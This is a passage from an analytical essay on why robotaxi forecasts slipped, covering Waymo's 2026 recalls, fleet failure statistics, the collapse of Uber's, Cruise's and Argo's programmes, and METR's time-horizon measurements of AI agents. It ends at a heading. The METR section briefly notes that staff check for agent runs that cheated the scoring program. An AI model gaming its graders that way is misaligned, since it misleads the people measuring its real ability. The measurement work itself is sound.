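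A small staff can serve a large fleet only if cars need help at different times. Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 assistants, and each car needs a minute of help every two hours. On average, about eight assistants are busy, and more than 20 cars need help at once only about 1/6,000 of the time. But if all 1,000 cars ask at once, the last one waits 50 minutes, and each car is stopped at a junction while it waits. Stanford CIS observed that some robotaxis blocked others, so the order in which staff released them also mattered.

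A company could not predict this from its records of ordinary days. Dark traffic lights are a single kind of situation, and an easy one, but in a power cut every car in the city encounters them within minutes. Waymo could let its cars cross without confirmation, but they would then make any mistakes the checks had been catching. Koopman urges companies to also plan for hurricanes and earthquakes before they experience one.

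### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed but kept going. The water swept it into a creek, SFist reported. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars.

The car had detected the hazard but responded too weakly, so the failure was in how it assessed the risk. SFist suggests that Waymo had overcorrected, since earlier versions of the software had stopped dead in traffic for small puddles. If so, the engineers had adjusted a threshold in a way that made needless stops less likely but weak responses to floods more likely. Telling a puddle from a flood is harder than adjusting a threshold, and human drivers may find it difficult too.

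On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood, without changing its driving software. It was still developing a final fix when it filed the recall. In May, it suspended service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reported. A smaller operating domain protects passengers only if the company can predict where the danger will be, and flash floods are hard to predict street by street.

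### Freeway construction zones

Freeway roadworks gave Waymo more trouble than any other situation in 2026. On April 11 and 19, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp-closure signs and into construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The road authorities had planned these closures in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing a lane and continued through the work zone.

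One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up in a construction zone that month despite the signs and flashing lights. Police chased it, and it then left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo took all its cars off freeways on May 19 and later recalled 3,871 of them. It said the software may have either failed to recognize the construction zones or given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The new software improved recognition, gave construction zones priority over other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a zone by mistake. Freeway rides resumed on June 25, and the update reached the last car on June 29.

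Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight cases between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Rivers adds that it briefly drove on the shoulder.

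Waymo narrowed the cars' operating domain on November 6 to keep them away from closed lanes, but three more cars drove into coned-off roadworks on November 9, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. On November 11 the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway service in other states too.

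On November 19 Waymo filed another recall, covering 4,488 cars, and it had no permanent repair for them. Waymo said that none of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury. California will lift the ban when Waymo demonstrates that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company is still testing on freeways with people at the wheel.

### An officer's hand signal

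Waymo filed a separate recall of the same 4,488 cars on the same day. A crash at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand prompted this recall. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the crash to May 8, 2026. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction.

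The software recognized the signal but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. A learner driver would know that an order to stop still applies when a lorry blocks the view of the officer. Each element of the scene was familiar, as in Koopman's example of the pedestrian with a hand on the stop sign, but here the software failed to retain information from a few seconds earlier. Waymo began updating its cars in mid-September and finished on November 6. It linked no other collision to the fault.

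### Did the repairs work?

The dates in these filings show how long Waymo took to repair a known fault, and what happened next.

| Problem | First event in the filing | Repair in all cars | Days | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | September 22, 2025 | November 17, 2025 | 56 | Most of the violations in NHTSA's 2026 inquiry |
| Flooded roads | April 20, 2026 | Limits on where cars drive, the same day | 0 | Service suspended in two states in May |
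| Freeway construction | April 11, 2026 | June 29, 2026 | 79 | 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days |
| Officer's hand signal | May 8, 2026 | November 6, 2026 | 182 | Too early to tell |

In all three cases where enough time has passed to judge, the problem came back after the first fix. In the simplest model of drive-fail-fix, engineers fix each problem perfectly the first time they meet it, which was clearly too optimistic for Waymo. The school-bus fault also came from a change made for another purpose, and side effects like this matter more as a system improves.

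An outsider can't tell from the freeway record whether the first repair, in June, cut the failure rate by nine tenths or left it unchanged. Waymo's fleet was growing, and the company added Austin to its freeway service in September, shortly before the new incidents. Comparing the failure rates before and after the repair would require the number of freeway miles, or of construction zones that the cars passed correctly.

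### From once in a lifetime to twice a week

At the February rate of four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would have driven about 23 million miles between October 1 and November 9. The eleven closed-lane incidents in that time work out to about one per two million miles of all its driving. By Arnoud's conversion, a person would need some 150 years to drive two million miles, so a person who made this mistake at the same rate would probably never make it. Waymo's fleet drove enough miles to make it about twice a week.

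Growth makes this worse because the number of incidents a week is the failure rate multiplied by the miles driven. A company that doubles its mileage has to halve its failure rate to keep weekly incidents from rising. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, though the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that crashes per million miles were falling. Residents who count incidents can therefore conclude that the service is getting more dangerous, while engineers who divide by miles conclude that it is getting safer.

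Waymo's cars also share their weaknesses, because they run identical software that tends to repeat an error wherever the conditions recur. On a single day in May, seven of them entered freeway lanes under construction. Human drivers have different habits, so one driver's mistake would be little help in predicting what the next would do. But a single software repair can reach thousands of cars within two weeks, as the first school-bus update did, which no campaign to educate human drivers could match.

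### Were these situations rare?

School buses run every school day, and roadworks are a normal part of freeway driving, so failures that were rare per mile still happened in common situations. This supports Koopman's complaint that companies use rarity as an excuse.

His own definition, which traces every driving mistake to a gap in training, also fits awkwardly, because Waymo's filings describe conflicts between priorities. The cars that passed school buses had often stopped for them first, so they had recognized the buses, but another goal then overrode the right response. More pictures of school buses would not obviously help. Two sensible rules may conflict in a very large number of ways, so these failures could also form a long tail, but one made up of interactions inside the software as much as strange sights on the road.

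Recalls also give a distorted view of the tail. A recall requires an identifiable defect and usually a pattern of similar events, so a failure that happens only once is unlikely to lead to one. Recalls therefore cover mainly repeated failures, and they would look much the same whether one-off failures were few or many. Estimating the size of the tail requires the number of situations seen exactly once, which is in Waymo's internal logs.

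Some critics claim more than the evidence supports. In his essay, Koopman writes that an acceptable level of remaining risk is "easily a decade away", if it comes at all. He bases this on news about robotaxis and the fact that the world keeps changing, without giving a failure rate or a trend. The recalls support his view that retraining is unreliable, but they don't show when the risk will become acceptable.

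### The crash record

Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, Rivers reports. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports the company's claim that they are "13 times safer" in crashes involving pedestrians, based on 170 million driverless miles, which would mean about 92% fewer such crashes. These are gains of about 1.3 and 1.1 nines over human drivers. Waymo collected the data and has an interest in the result, although the Los Angeles Times also found a falling crash rate in federal data, which is consistent with the company's claims.

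Robotaxis are hard to compare fairly with human drivers. Koopman points out in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that the human average includes drunk drivers, teenagers, bad weather and twenty-year-old cars without modern safety equipment. A new robotaxi on good city streets would look safer than that average even if it drove no better than a careful person in the same car. Koopman concedes that companies have made progress in adjusting for these differences. A gap of more than tenfold also leaves room for a large error in the comparison. If a fair comparison halved the human crash rate, a 95% reduction would become 90%.

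The evidence on deaths is much thinner. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 2.2 deaths in 200 million miles. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would have about an 11% chance of causing none over that distance, so even a record of no deaths wouldn't show at the usual 95% confidence level that the cars are safer. The evidence could improve quickly if Waymo's cars are as good as it claims. At four million miles a week, the fleet would take under five months to add the 75 million miles needed to reach RAND's minimum of 275 million. If the cars' death rate were only 20% lower than that of human drivers, the fleet would need 11 billion miles by RAND's estimate. That would take over 50 years at the current pace, or five or six years if the fleet's mileage doubled every year.

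Even a long driving record is weaker evidence of safety when the software changes often. Koopman warned that an update could introduce a serious problem that past mileage would not predict, and the August 2025 release did this on a small scale. It made cars drive past school buses, but crash statistics would not have shown the problem because nobody was hit.

### Safer on average, and still unacceptable?

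Koopman mainly objects to judging safety by the average death rate. He imagines that every car in America becomes autonomous and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims are children in school crossings, hit by cars speeding through red lights. Few people would call that a success, although it saves 30,000 lives a year. He concludes that a lower average death rate is only one of several conditions a driverless car must meet. The car should also obey traffic law, avoid crashes that a competent professional driver would avoid, and not shift danger from passengers to pedestrians or other groups.

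His example is deliberately extreme, and nothing in Waymo's record resembles it. In the most serious case, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, are still examining that crash. The bus and freeway failures did fit his description of a risk "hot spot", a recognizable pattern of danger to particular people. Those failures put schoolchildren and road workers at risk, while passengers got most of the benefit of the cars being safer on average.

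The opposing argument is that strictness also leads to injuries. If Waymo's figures are even roughly right, moving miles from its cars back to human drivers causes more injuries, and stories about robotaxis never mention the people hurt. Koopman regards this argument as a way of deflecting criticism, but the harm is real and his conditions include no estimate of it.

In practice regulators have been able to compromise between the two. California removed Waymo's cars from freeways, where one kind of failure kept happening, and left them on city streets, where the company continued to provide over half a million trips a week. A limited operating domain makes that compromise possible. It also means that Waymo's crash figures cover only the places and conditions in which the company and its regulators let the cars drive, and don't measure how the same cars would perform elsewhere.

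### Tesla's smaller experiment

Tesla's first paid rides in Austin, in June 2025, had a safety monitor in the car, so they gave little evidence of how the software would perform alone. The company has since launched the Cybercab there, and NHTSA opened an investigation one day later, the Los Angeles Times reported. Tesla, Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, all claim to be safer than human drivers. But Tesla and Zoox have far fewer driverless miles than Waymo, so a clean record would be weak evidence that rare situations are less of a problem for them.

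## Was the long tail the reason the dates were missed?

In 2026 Waymo's cars were still driving into roadworks, even though the company had money, years of practice and permission to operate in several states. That makes the long tail a plausible reason for the missed dates, but other things also went wrong. A test car killed a pedestrian, a pandemic shut down much of the economy, investors grew cautious, and two of the best-funded companies closed. Executives also complained about costs, regulators and immature technology.

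The long-tail explanation leads to some predictions that rival explanations don't. If it is right, engineers should have mastered ordinary driving early, leaving mostly strange failures. Delays should have occurred even at rich companies and in places with permissive laws, and driverless vehicles should have arrived first where surprises were fewest.

### Had the cars mastered ordinary driving?

The long tail was probably the reason Waymo missed its dates. By November 2017 the company was testing cars on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat, and the problems Arnoud described a few months later were odd ones, such as a mannequin in a pickup truck.

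Uber planned to open a driverless service in Arizona by December 2018, but its cars were far behind Waymo's. *Uber’s self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayshi, 2018) reported that in March 2018 the company was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per intervention by a safety driver in Arizona. Waymo's cars had averaged nearly 5,600 miles in California. The two companies drove on different roads and may have counted interventions differently, but taken at face value the gap is 2.6 nines, or about seven years' work at the pace Cruise later achieved. Uber's cars had trouble in construction zones and beside tall vehicles. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reported that they had also run red lights in San Francisco in December 2016.

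After five years and about $2.5 billion, Uber's car still couldn't go more than half a mile without a problem. Slashdot's *How Uber Wasted $2.5 Billion on Self-Driving Cars* quotes an email in which a manager told the chief executive that the car "struggles with simple routes and simple maneuvers".

Cruise had similar trouble in 2018, according to a Reuters investigation published in Carrier Management (2018) that drew on eight current and former employees and executives of GM and Cruise. Its cars struggled to tell whether an object was moving, so they hesitated beside rows of parked motorcycles. They sometimes missed pedestrians or braked for bicycles that weren't there. The Information reported that during a demonstration ride for the head of Honda, a Cruise investor, the software switched itself off after about 20 minutes while the car was moving. The safety driver took over, and Cruise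 had to send a second car.

Such failures continued after Cruise opened its service. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, describes two crashes. In June 2022, a Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn because its software wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would also turn, and that car hit it. In March 2023, another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected correct laser readings.

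All of these would be edge cases by Koopman's broad definition, but left turns and parked motorcycles are common in San Francisco. The usual story is that companies learned ordinary driving early and spent the remaining years on strange situations, which fits Waymo much better than Uber or Cruise.

### Shocks that came after the first delays

If a sudden event caused the delays, projects should have been on schedule until it happened. Most were already late.

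| Event | When | What had already slipped |
|---|---|---|
| An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg | March 2018 | Musk's dates of December 2017 and January 2018, and Cruise's first deadline under GM |
| The pandemic | From early 2020 | Cruise's launch, from 2018 to 2019 and then indefinitely, and Volvo's 2021 model |
| Investment fell from its 2021 peak | 2022 | Forecasts for 2020 and 2021 by Baidu, Renault-Nissan, Ford and Lyft |
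| A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian | October 2023 | Every missed date in the list of seventeen forecasts |

Herzberg was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, when the Uber car hit her. The federal investigation, which Rinehart (2024) summarizes in *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*, found that the safety driver was watching television on her phone and that Uber hadn't designed its software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. People do that every day, so the best-known death involving a driverless car is a poor example of a rare situation. Uber halted its tests, which ended its plan for that December. But investors kept funding driverless cars. Starting two months after the crash, SoftBank and Honda committed $5 billion to Cruise alone.

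Rinehart calls the pandemic a turning point because it made ride-hailing companies cut costs. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in December 2020, and Lyft closed its own in 2021. Fortune (2020) reported that Uber invested $400 million in Aurora, which took over the unit, so Uber in effect paid to hand it over. Uber would have had more reason to keep the unit if its robotaxi had been nearly finished. Cruise dropped its 2019 launch before the pandemic, and Waymo opened to the public during it, in October 2020.

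### Law and liability

If law had been the main obstacle, companies would have had finished cars waiting for permission, and services would have opened promptly in permissive states. Arizona took a hands-off approach until its governor suspended Uber's permission to test there, days after Herzberg's death. By then Uber had been testing in the state for at least a year, and its cars still couldn't reliably go 13 miles without an intervention. In October 2018, Cruise still said it would launch the following year, but it hadn't applied for California's permits to carry passengers without a driver. When it gave up that date in July 2019, its chief executive told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that he saw "a clear line of sight" to regulatory approval.

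Liability seems to have mattered even less. Rinehart, who considers the legal worries overblown, points out that product liability law had already proved adequate for cruise control, and that parties have settled several cases since 2018. State legislatures were mostly encouraging, and 15 of them passed 18 laws on autonomous vehicles in 2018 alone.

Law better explains why driverless cars don't operate in some places today. In Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026), Uber's head of autonomous vehicle policy says the company won't succeed in Chicago, Boston or New York without addressing local concerns such as jobs, congestion and safety. Those cities also get snow, so politics may not be the only obstacle. And some legal limits are a response to edge cases, as when California banned Waymo from freeways after its cars drove into closed lanes.

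### Why Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo

A shortage of money can't explain the earliest delays, because companies had plenty. GM paid a billion dollars for Cruise in 2016. Early in 2017 Ford committed the same amount to two-month-old Argo, and Intel agreed to pay $15.3 billion for Mobileye, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Google Has Spent Over $1.1 Billion on Self-Driving Tech*.

Argo's closure in October 2022 is harder to explain by a lack of money. Investment had fallen, but Argo's owners were rich. Ford, one of them, had $32 billion in cash, and its finance chief, John Lawler, said on the *Third Quarter 2022 Earnings Conference Call* (2022) that the company was "not capital constrained". He said a profitable Level 4 business at scale would take much longer than Ford had expected, and that a meaningful business was at least five years away.

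Jim Farley, the chief executive, said the industry had invested over $100 billion and nobody had defined a profitable business model at scale. He named three breakthroughs that it still needed:

- reliable sensors at a low cost
- software that could run on limited computing power without restricting when and where an electric car could drive
- neural networks that could drive more safely than people, even in complicated cities.

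Only the last of these clearly concerns the tail. Farley also pointed to the cost of depots, detailed maps and a large fleet, and to the need for a second fleet with human drivers for weather that the driverless cars couldn't handle. The tail is the reason for that second fleet, although its cost would count as an operating expense.

Ford had other reasons. Farley said the biggest factor was growing confidence in Ford's own engineers, whose simpler driver-assistance systems Ford could sell much sooner. Doug Field, who led the company's advanced technology work, said talent was scarcer than capital. Farley also said Argo had been expected to raise money on public markets, which had become harder. AutoInformed (2022) goes further, saying Argo's failure to attract new investors forced Ford's decision. Ford could have funded Argo alone but didn't want to.

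Volkswagen withdrew from Argo AI because Ford did, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Fortune (2022). Wessling (2022) reported in *Ford CEO gives insight into Argo AI's shutdown* that Volkswagen's chief executive, Oliver Blume, spoke of offering customers powerful functions as early and as cheaply as possible.

These explanations come from executives who were announcing a $2.7 billion write-down, and "the toughest technical problem of our time", in Farley's phrase, is a more comfortable reason to give than a poor investment. Still, their account fits the long tail in that ample funding did not get the work finished quickly, and Ford came to expect a long final stretch that it had not foreseen.

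### Was each ride too expensive?

If cost per ride was the problem, companies should have had cars that drove well and lost money. Cruise lost money, but most of it must have gone on development and preparations to expand. Its operating losses since 2016 were more than $10 billion, against revenue of less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. Brooks put its losses in 2022 at $5 million a day when it had about 32 cars in service, which is more than $150,000 per car per day. Sensors and cleaning can't cost nearly that much, so cheaper sensors would have saved Cruise very little.

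Cost also doesn't explain why test cars needed safety drivers, since a test car doesn't have to make a profit. A company whose only problem was the price of its sensors could have run a few expensive cars with nobody inside, but Cruise had no cars running that way in October 2018.

Money contributed to Cruise's end, but *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (Mathews, 2024) traces the company's fall to October 2, 2023. That day, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. The crisis therefore began with a clear edge case, but Cruise's handling of it made matters worse.

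*With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024) recounts how GM kept promising for more than a year that Cruise's robotaxis would return. GM stopped funding them in December 2024. It cited the time and money needed to expand and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market", and expected to save over $1 billion a year (GM, 2024). Cruise was resuming operations by then, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. GM's mention of competition counts against any claim that the technology was impossible, since its rivals were succeeding with it.

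### Mines before cities, and zones before everywhere

Komatsu, a Japanese maker of heavy equipment, put driverless haul trucks into commercial service at a Chilean copper mine in 2008, twelve years before Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public. The trucks repeat the same routes, and the mine's managers control who else drives there, so the trucks meet few surprises. Their early success shows that computers could handle routine driving long before they could handle a city, as the long-tail explanation predicts.

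The comparison is imperfect, though. A mine is private land, so traffic law hardly matters, and a haul truck costs millions of dollars, so expensive sensors add little to its price. But permissive law in Arizona hadn't brought Uber close to a driverless car by March 2018, and generous funding didn't produce a driverless Cruise by 2019. If those two differences are set aside, the main one left is the open road itself, with its pedestrians, other drivers and roadworks. Ordinary driving is also harder on an open road, so the comparison can't show how much of the extra difficulty comes from rare situations.

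Services limited to particular cities also came years before any car that drives everywhere. The long tail could explain this, but so could cost and law, because companies must map each city and often need its goodwill. Cruise's late-night hours in 2022 are better evidence for the long tail, because a company worried mainly about the cost of its cars would run them when demand was highest. Cruise gave up the busiest hours, which makes sense if it was avoiding difficult traffic, though regulators may also have preferred quiet hours.

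Uber (2026) expects the same pattern to continue. It says 8,000 American cities where it operates "likely won't be workable" for driverless cars in the foreseeable future, and lists severe weather, emergencies, mapping and infrastructure among the difficulties. Uber earns its money from human drivers and wants cities to accept them alongside driverless cars, so it has an interest in that forecast.

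### Did better methods have to come first?

Perhaps the methods of 2016 could not have solved the problem, however many incremental fixes engineers made. Progress should then have stalled until something new arrived, and then jumped. Uber's unit did stall. The manager complained in the 2020 email that it had "failed to evolve and produce meaningful progress". Cruise also planned to replace much of its technology. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told Reuters in 2018 that the next generation of hardware, software and sensors would help fix the problems employees described.

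California's disengagement figures show no clear jump, but they are too crude to rule out an important change of method. Steady improvement may also depend on a series of new methods. Waymo reached about a dozen cities within about four years of Farley's call for breakthroughs, so either the breakthroughs came quickly or a service of that size didn't need them.

"The tail was long" and "the methods were too weak" may describe the same delay, because a better learning method can shorten the tail. Telling the two explanations apart would require failure rates for old and new software on the same roads.

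### What people inside the companies knew

Shortly after GM bought Cruise in 2016, Cruise's leaders acknowledged internally that they faced a decade-long technical challenge, a former employee told Reuters, and Vogt asked staff not to burn themselves out. By October 2018 a GM source said, "Nothing is on schedule." That same autumn Vogt still said that Cruise was on track for 2019.

Vogt also said that ten engineers could get a car to drive around the block, but that a commercial product was "about 10,000 times harder". If he meant a failure rate 10,000 times lower, that would be four more nines of reliability, which would take more than ten years at the pace of improvement in Cruise's later disengagement reports. But he probably meant the number loosely, and nobody knew that pace in 2018.

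The warnings at Uber were about immediate danger. Efrati reports in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* that five days before Herzberg's death, a manager told the self-driving unit's top executives that the software was dangerous and warned them about the backup drivers. Some employees had objected in 2017 when Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

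Some outsiders were sceptical too. Cummings urged a Senate committee in 2016 to regulate artificial intelligence in cars, RAND published its mileage calculations the same year, and Brooks published his cautious dates in January 2018. But Robohub's *Waymo is first, but is Cruise second, and how can you tell?* (2018) pointed out that teams' progress was very hard to judge from outside, because they usually had a car doing demonstration runs within a year. Analysts who had nothing to sell may have trusted the companies' dates.

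### Why did people who knew about the tail still miss?

Developers may have underestimated the long tail. The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Hofstadter's law is the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's joke that a task always takes longer than expected, even when the planner allows for Hofstadter's law.

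If executives sincerely underestimated the work, they should have missed their private targets as well as their public ones, and Cruise did. It missed the first deadline it had set with GM within a year of the purchase, and it failed to reach a million test miles a month by early 2018. Cruise said it had set the mileage goal when it did much of its testing in places like suburban Phoenix, and had since moved to harder streets in San Francisco. Uber was struggling to meet a target of only 13 miles per human intervention. Private targets couldn't impress the public, so missing them is good evidence of sincere error. But both companies mostly underestimated the work left on common situations.

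Executives also had reasons to announce early dates. If those reasons determined the dates, private forecasts should have been later than public ones, and outside investors should have protected themselves against delay. On November 30, 2017, GM announced a service for 2019, two years ahead of Ford's target (Jenkins, 2017, *GM Wants to Bring an Uber-Like Self-Driving Car Service to Big Cities*). SoftBank and Honda, which had examined the company, agreed to invest in 2018 on terms that gave them some protection if it missed that date. SoftBank would pay more than half of its $2.25 billion only when Cruise could run fully driverless cars commercially, and Honda would pay most of its $2.8 billion after 2019, over 12 years.

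Similar contracts exist today. According to Fortune (2026), Uber will buy 10,000 robotaxis from the carmaker Rivian only if Rivian meets development milestones, while the companies talk of two cities in 2028 and 25 by 2031. The payment terms of such deals are probably a better guide to what the parties expect than their public announcements.

A harsher possibility is that some dates were never forecasts. Around May 2016 Uber projected 13,000 autonomous vehicles by 2019, and four months later it raised the figure to more than 75,000, according to a Fast Company article quoted in Mind Matters' *Even Uber didn’t believe in Uber’s self-driving taxis* (2019). FreightWaves' *Uber planned on running 13,000 self-driving taxis by 2019* ties the larger figure to 13 cities in 2022. Engineers could not have learned enough in four months to justify a sixfold increase. The projections became public through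 *Rebuttal Expert Report of Walter Bratic* (2017), which disputed the damages Waymo claimed from Uber for stolen trade secrets. Uber therefore had a reason in court to make its plans look speculative, so the Mind Matters headline may overstate Uber's disbelief in them.

Tesla's 2016 video of a car apparently driving itself raises similar doubts. Rinehart reports that an engineer later testified to helping stage it with Musk's knowledge, and that the car had crashed. This is evidence that the demonstration was misleading, but Musk could still have believed the dates he gave.

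Sincere underestimation, encouraged by investors' interest in early dates, fits Cruise best. The "decade-long challenge" may suggest that the public date was insincere, but it rests on one former employee's memory. Cruise could also have sincerely targeted 2019 for a first, limited service while expecting the whole problem to take a decade, a distinction Urmson made too. Uber's 2016 projections look more like a sales pitch.

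### How much of the delay belongs to the tail?

The long tail was only a small part of why the first city services missed their dates. Uber and Cruise promised these services for 2018 to 2020, and their cars were still failing in common situations as those dates approached. Cruise was three years late mostly because it hadn't finished ordinary work and had set too early a date.

The slow growth from one metropolitan area in 2020 to about a dozen cities in 2026 had several causes. Argo and Cruise might have been running services in several of those cities if their owners had kept funding them. Waymo needed cars, depots, maps and permission, and it also had to deal with school buses, floods and roadworks. The public evidence isn't enough to say with confidence how much of those six years each cause accounts for.

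The long tail is most convincing as an explanation for why there is still no driverless car that can go everywhere. By 2020 Waymo had money, a permissive state and cars that drove well on ordinary streets, which were most of the things missing according to the rival explanations. Six years later it still had to keep its cars away from some roads because of what they might meet there. Most of the famous forecasts were for something close to a car that can go everywhere, so the tail is probably the main reason they still haven't come true. It is a weaker explanation for why they missed their original dates, because many companies' cars still had trouble with much more ordinary things at the time.

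## How reliable are general-purpose AI systems, and how fast is that improving?

A driverless car's reliability can be measured in failures per mile. General-purpose AI has no obvious equivalent of the mile, because its tasks range from adding two numbers to weeks of programming. The most widely used substitute is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it.

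METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The time horizon is the length of task that AI agents can complete at a given success rate. Agents are language models with tools that let them take many steps on their own. METR found that the best agents' time horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it needs a success rate far above 50%, and at higher rates the time horizon is much shorter.

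### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR pays people with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do its tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR defines the task's length as the average time of people's successful attempts. An agent then tries each task six times, and a program checks the results, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff also look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program.

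METR then fits a curve to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, which means that the probability of success on a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β)

T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of T₅₀ × 4^(−1/β). This is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, but only a sixteenth if β is 0.5, because success then falls slowly over a wide range of lengths.

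A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of a given length, and the odds on individual tasks can vary widely. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its unreliability therefore came from particular tasks it could not do, and trying again would not have helped.

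### The gap between 50% and 80%

METR's estimates for three Anthropic models show how much the horizon shrinks when the required success rate rises:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, on the older task suite | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version, May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | At most 0.19 |

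Opus 4.5 could do tasks almost five times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet could at a 50% success rate, but less than twice as long at 80%. About half a year later, Mythos Preview could do tasks almost seven times as long as Opus 4.5 could at 80%. That jump exaggerates the trend, because Opus 4.5 was unusually weak at 80% compared with models that had similar results at 50%, and METR had changed its task suite in between.

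METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate across many models, with original doubling times of 212 and 213 days. Growth has since sped up. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at about four months.

The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, its estimate of Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose by 11%. Two months later, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which cut its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find the limit of an agent's ability, METR needs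 tasks that the agent fails, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR now regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

The 80% horizon suffers less from this problem. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, points out that Mythos Preview had exhausted METR's tasks only at the 50% level. He adds that a test requiring only 50% success does not measure reliability, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%.

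The task lengths are also uncertain. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates them because, according to its note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026), people often failed for irrelevant reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including those failures would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

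Each tenfold increase in the time a task takes people may not add the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A small change in ability could greatly change an 80% horizon that falls between 2 and 30 minutes, as Opus 4.5's does.

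METR extended its tests again in November 2026 to include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities needed for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

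### Ord's half-life model

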